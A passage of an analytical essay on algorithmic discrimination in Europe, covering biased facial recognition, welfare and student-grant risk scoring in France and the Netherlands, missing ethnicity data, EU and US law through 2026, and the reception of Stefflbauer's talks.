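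Stefflbauer favours the usual explanation for errors of this kind. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch gives it in an interview published by EKF (2024), Switzerland's federal commission for women's issues. She says that developers train face recognition far more on white men, so it recognises women and people of colour less well. She adds that data are only one of many causes of algorithmic discrimination. The British tests measured how the software performed but did not establish what caused its errors.

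Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over its live facial recognition cameras, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. One ground was that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though its duty to promote equality required it to. The judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the supplier would not disclose its training data and the force had not found out for itself.

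A Dutch case shows how hard it is to prove such bias against one person. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, took online exams in 2020 under Proctorio, a program that watches for cheating through a webcam. It repeatedly failed to detect her face, and she sat her exams with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints, decided that her evidence was enough to presume discrimination, so the university had to prove otherwise.

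The university then produced log data from her exams and those of other students. In October 2023 the institute accepted that her skin colour had not caused her more trouble, although it said that the university should have handled her complaint more carefully. Pocornie's experience closely resembles the failures to detect Black faces described in "Future Tense". Her case was unusually well supported, with published research on face detection behind it, but it failed because of the log data from her exams.

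### Welfare checks and student grants

Welfare offices use scores to decide whom to investigate. Under the French system described earlier, inspectors visit single parents about three times as often as they visit other recipients. For example, if 1,600 of 10,000 recipients were single parents and inspectors made 1,000 visits, single parents would get 360 of them, or 22.5 per 100 recipients, and the other 8,400 recipients would get 640, or 7.6 per 100.

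Nearly all of these parents are mothers, so this is unequal targeting by gender. The figures don't cover race, so they don't show how the score treats Black or North African families. The family benefits fund defends the score as a way to find files likely to contain errors, including those of families whose circumstances change often. Comparing the results of visits could test that defence. If inspectors found substantial errors in 30% of visits to single parents and 30% of other visits, the extra visits would at least be in line with the error rate. If they found them in 15% of visits to single parents and 30% of other visits, the fund would be checking single parents too readily. In October 2024 a group of 15 organisations, including Amnesty International France, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

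Dutch regulators found that the tax administration had discriminated by nationality. It used a model to score the risk of childcare benefit applications, partly by whether the applicant was Dutch, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and many had to repay sums that ruined them.

The tax administration had a reason to hold some of this information, because foreigners need a lawful right of residence to claim. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this did not justify using nationality to score risk, and called the practice discriminatory. It fined the administration €2.75 million the following year. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration. Harsh repayment rules and officials' own suspicions also caused much of the harm, so the number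 of ruined families doesn't measure the effect of the risk score alone.

A second Dutch case fits Stefflbauer's reference to education, and it is the best European example of a proxy at work. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and the student finance agency DUO used a simple profile to choose whose address to check. It scored them on three things:

- the type of education, with vocational students rated as riskier than university students
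- age, with younger students rated as riskier
- the distance to the parents' home, with a short distance rated as riskier

The profile contained no nationality, name or country of birth. Researchers could test it because Statistics Netherlands could link the students to records of their parents' origins, which few European countries could do. Students with a non-European migration background were selected considerably more often. The education minister apologised in 2024, the data protection authority found the selection discriminatory, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Staff had written the profile from assumptions about who cheats, so indirect discrimination can arise without machine learning or biased training data.

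### Suing, and slowing down

Stefflbauer's proposed remedies changed over the two years of these talks. In the 2021 lecture she asked how individuals might hide parts of themselves to avoid being categorised. She addressed the keynote, subtitled "you can't save the world alone", to software engineers, testers and product managers who want to "slow the Automation of Everything", and referred to "real-life courts of justice". Collective action is a better plan than hiding for most of the systems described here, because a driver can't easily change a number plate and a student can't avoid matching a profile they don't know exists.

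Lawsuits have stopped some systems outright. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a system the Dutch government had used to combine data from many agencies and look for welfare fraud, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. As with the Gangs Matrix, the claimants won on privacy. The court noted a risk of discrimination but did not have to decide whether any had occurred, since the government had disclosed too little about how the model worked. Privacy and data protection claims are often easier to win because the claimant doesn't need figures on how other groups fared. But an operator that loses such a case can fix its paperwork and transparency and keep using a score that still affects migrants more heavily.

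Lawsuits also come late, and the Finnish applicant waited almost three years for a ruling on one purchase. Engineers and testers can act before anybody is harmed by measuring error rates for each group, considering those rates when they set the threshold, and making sure that people the software fails can reach a human being. Testing was not enough in the British searches, where testers found the bias and police chiefs raised the threshold, but the change was reversed because forces wanted more leads.

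Amsterdam is the best-documented example of a public body that slowed down to test an algorithm before deciding whether to adopt it. The city spent several years building a model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It excluded nationality and gender from the model's inputs, consulted welfare recipients and tested the model for bias. An early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model instead wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants and women, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city dropped it and left the selection to the caseworkers.

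## Does Europe underrate these harms compared with the United States?

No statement by Stefflbauer comparing algorithmic discrimination in Europe and the United States has been found. The June 2021 interview and the surviving abstracts of her talks contain no such comparison, and her 2019 essay criticises the technology industry in general. She may have made the comparison in a talk that has no transcript.

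Sarah Chander of the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), an alliance of anti-racist organisations, made a similar argument in spring 2020. In her ENAR essay *Data racism*, she wrote that AI and other data-driven sorting systems are "often pigeonholed as a 'US issue'". The essay doesn't mention Stefflbauer or name anyone who holds the view Chander attacks. Chander answers that view with a list of European systems, including a Dutch police program meant to predict which children under 12 will become criminals and iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that used facial analysis to judge whether travellers were telling the truth.

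Chander uses the term "data racism" for systems that mainly target migrants and people of colour or affect them disproportionately. The term is broader than "algorithmic discrimination" because it includes systems that an operator could justify in court.

The news site Politico ran an article in March 2021 headlined "Europe's artificial intelligence blindspot: Race". The Berkman Klein Center's *Europe's artificial intelligence blindspot* (2021) includes a passage quoting the human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow criticising a "blind vision that anything that can be automated is a good thing".

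Both pieces show that these harms occur in Europe and that campaigners thought officials were neglecting them, but neither compares this neglect with American neglect. Europeans often use American examples, though. In slides for a course on EU anti-discrimination law, Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrates discriminatory pricing with the Princeton Review, a US test-preparation company that charged different prices in different postcodes. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2015 that Asians were almost twice as likely as other people to be offered a higher price. Most of the failures in Stefflbauer's "Future Tense" also involve American companies or researchers.

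ProPublica could do this analysis because the US census publishes the racial make-up of each postcode area. In much of Europe, a journalist with the same list of prices would have had no such data to compare it with.

### The missing figures

Britain's census has asked about ethnicity since 1991, but many EU countries don't ask. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not classify people by race or ethnic origin. German official statistics record "migration background", which depends on a person's and their parents' citizenship at birth, or on when the family arrived.

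Migration background is a poor substitute for race. A Black German whose family has been German for generations doesn't have one, while a white Canadian in Berlin does. Suppose that applicant screening software passes 40% of applicants without a migration background. Of another 1,000 applicants who have one, 600 are white Europeans, who also pass at a rate of 40%, and 400 are racialized people, who pass at 20%. The software then passes 240 + 80 = 320 of the 1,000, or 32%. An auditor would calculate a ratio of 32/40 = 0.80, which is just high enough to avoid concern in the United States, where a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The ratio for the racialized applicants is 20/40 = 0.50, but an auditor who only has data on migration background can't calculate it.

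US lenders have to report the race of mortgage applicants. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup used those reports and found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The banking industry objected that the public data left out credit scores, so the gap may partly reflect differences The Markup couldn't see. Germany has no comparable records, so nobody can do the same analysis of German mortgages.

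Europe's reluctance to record race doesn't necessarily mean indifference. Nazi officials used population records to find Jews and Roma, and many people in minority groups still distrust official lists. Germany has also begun to measure racism in other ways. In July 2020, its parliament commissioned a national monitor of discrimination and racism, which is run by the research institute DeZIM. DeZIM's *Rassismusforschung III* (2026) describes the monitor as a long-term project that involves the communities affected. The institute expects it to help Germany meet its international duties to collect data on racial discrimination.

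Some tests, such as the Italian insurance audit, don't require population statistics. But they work only when outsiders can submit invented cases, and outsiders can't do that with a police or welfare score.

### Nationality and migration status

The EU's main law on race, the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, bans direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection, housing, and goods and services. Article 3(2) excludes different treatment based on nationality and treatment that follows from the legal status of non-EU citizens.

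If hiring software deducted points for a foreign passport, a Romanian applicant in Berlin could challenge it under the EU's free movement rules, which forbid employers to disadvantage citizens of other member states. A Syrian refugee could not rely on those rules and would have to show that the software was using nationality as a proxy for ethnic origin. Some non-EU citizens, such as those with long-term resident status, have separate rights to equal treatment, and some countries' own laws go further than the EU's Racial Equality Directive.

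The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes made discrimination by proxy hard to prove. In 2017 it ruled on a case involving Jyske Finans, a Danish lender that had asked a Danish citizen buying a car for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The court held that country of birth is not enough by itself to establish ethnic origin, and found no discrimination. A lender's software could require the same extra proof from thousands of people.

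Two years earlier the court had been more receptive. An electricity company in Bulgaria had put meters six or seven metres up, out of reach, in a mainly Roma district, but at a normal height elsewhere. The court said that this could be discrimination by ethnic origin even though the company's rule referred only to a district. The cases differed in their evidence, because the claimant in Bulgaria could connect the district with Roma people, whereas "born outside the EU" covers people of many ethnic origins. Claimants challenging a score built from dozens of details would find it harder to connect the score with a particular ethnic origin.

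Police work mostly falls outside the directive. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, does cover it, and Article 14 prohibits discrimination on grounds including race, colour and national origin. But Article 14 applies only in connection with another Convention right, such as respect for private life.

The gaps are therefore most serious for FrauenLoop trainees with non-EU passports. They are less serious for women of colour with German citizenship, who have the directive's full protection at work but may lack the statistics to prove their case.

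### What European institutions have done

The European Commission had taken up the subject before Politico called race a blind spot. Its special report, *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2020), examined how far gender equality and non-discrimination law could deal with the problem. Among other preventive measures, it recommended diverse and well-trained IT teams, which is close to Stefflbauer's remedy. In Germany, the federal anti-discrimination agency commissioned *Coded Bias* (Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, 2023), a legal opinion on whether the country's equal treatment act protects people against algorithmic decisions.

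The largest response to these harms is the EU AI Act. For uses it classes as high-risk, developers must examine their training and test data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom clients will use the system. Developers must also design the system so that a human can oversee it. The Act sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups, so developers and regulators have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

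These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In mid-2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Use | Already banned or restricted | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Bias checks and human oversight for software that filters applications or evaluates candidates |
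| Credit | No ban specific to credit scoring | The same for scores of people's creditworthiness; lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Policing | Predicting that a person will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | The same for several kinds of risk assessment and profiling; police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Biometric systems | Inferring race from bodily features, with a narrow exception; most live face recognition by police in public | The same for remote identification; two people must normally confirm a match, though laws can exempt police |

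The Act's ban on emotion recognition software is narrow. In the abstract for a 2021 lecture, Stefflbauer mentioned office entrances that open when someone smiles. Under the Act's preamble, merely detecting a smile doesn't count as recognising an emotion, so such a door might remain legal as long as its software doesn't infer how the person feels.

The Act also misses some of the clearest European cases. It covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Dutch student grant profile, which used three risk factors written by people, would probably fall outside it, as would a simple keyword filter for CVs. The high-risk list includes life and health insurance but not car insurance, the subject of the Italian audit. Equality law still applies to all of these, so the gaps in how it covers nationality matter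 more.

Protection is even weaker at the border. Although the Act treats migration as high-risk, it gives the authorities in charge of it extra time and secrecy. An open letter published by Amnesty International (2022) objected to a planned exemption for the EU's large migration databases, which were to hold more than 300 million records. The final Act gives those systems until the end of 2030 to comply. In a 2024 article listed by the Gunda Werner Institute, Lena Rohrbach argued that exemptions for security authorities leave people fleeing with less protection than everyone else.

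The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation responsible for the Convention, is separate from the EU. It has published policy guidelines on algorithmic discrimination for equality bodies, the national offices that help victims of discrimination. It also published *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a study by Xenidis produced with equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal. The guidelines are not binding, but equality bodies can investigate patterns that no single applicant could see. Two EU directives that member states had to implement by June 2026 require governments to give these bodies independence and adequate resources.

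This makes it hard to argue that European institutions regard algorithmic discrimination as an American problem. It is less clear whether they protect people from it. In *European law and algorithmic bias*, Xenidis (2024) called the EU's approach pioneering but thought it had a long way to go. German legal writing still treats the gaps in protection as unresolved, as shown by the subtitle of *Objektive Künstliche Intelligenz als Mythos* (2026), a law journal article on AI's supposed objectivity.

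### The United States in 2026

The US Supreme Court developed the idea behind indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, in a 1971 ruling on employment tests. When Chander wrote, federal agencies could still use it against an employer whose software disadvantaged Black applicants without a business need.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law at work, then began closing its disparate impact complaints, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Rejected applicants can still bring their own suits against employers, because disparate impact remains in the employment statute. The best-known suit is by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says that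 screening software from the company Workday helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs. In 2025 a judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants too.

States have moved in different directions:

- Illinois has banned employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.
- California's employment rules have covered automated decision systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.
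- Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's original law for criticism.

Unlike the EU AI Act, a New York City rule requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit with selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. But when researchers checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether the rule covers their software.

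By late 2026, the EU had stricter laws on paper than the US federal government, but had postponed many of their provisions. The United States still had better data on race and more experience using it in court. Europe's data collection therefore supports the claim that it underrates these harms much more than its legislation does.

### How people received Stefflbauer's arguments

Stefflbauer's most prominent political audience was at the European Parliament on 12 December 2019, at a hearing titled "Automated Discrimination?". The Greens/EFA group, which held about a tenth of the seats, organised the hearing, not the Parliament as a whole. The group's programme lists her as one of five speakers on the opening panel, alongside a human rights lawyer, a privacy researcher, a professor of pattern recognition and a journalist. The panel had 75 minutes, including a response from a Commission official.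 Her Silbersalz Festival biography calls the appearance a keynote, which the programme doesn't support.

The Commission official scheduled to respond to her panel was Gabriele Mazzini, who later led the drafting of the AI Act proposal. Without a transcript or a later reference to her, there is no evidence that her remarks changed anything in the law. There is also no evidence that they influenced the Commission's special report, whose recommendation on diverse teams could have come from the large existing literature.

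Her writing has reached readers mainly through republication. HackerNoon tagged the 2019 essay as a top story, and the Gunda Werner Institute republished it. The World Economic Forum and the Malaysian newspaper The Star both carried the 2021 interview. The Star's version, *Women find helping hand to break into tech jobs in Germany* (2021), attributed the warning about foreign schools and maternity leave to FrauenLoop in its opening lines. Both versions are copies of one news agency article, so they widened her audience without adding independent support for what she said.

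Stefflbauer's invitations to speak are similarly weak evidence. The talks listed in her Humanity in Action biography show that organisers thought she had something to contribute, but not that they agreed with her.

No published rebuttal of Stefflbauer or detailed reply to her has turned up, and it is unknown how often researchers cite her. The lack of replies doesn't imply agreement, because most of her case exists only in speech and she rarely names a European product or authority whose representatives might want to answer. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of pattern recognition, may have disagreed with her on stage.

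Chander's essay contains an objection that applies to Stefflbauer's remedy. Chander agrees that the technology industry's lack of diversity shapes its products, but complains that the usual responses, "fairness and ethics, training and diversity", leave out the question of whether some systems should exist at all. If a program predicts which children will become criminals, a more diverse team might make it more accurate for Black children, but Chander would rather police did not have such a program.
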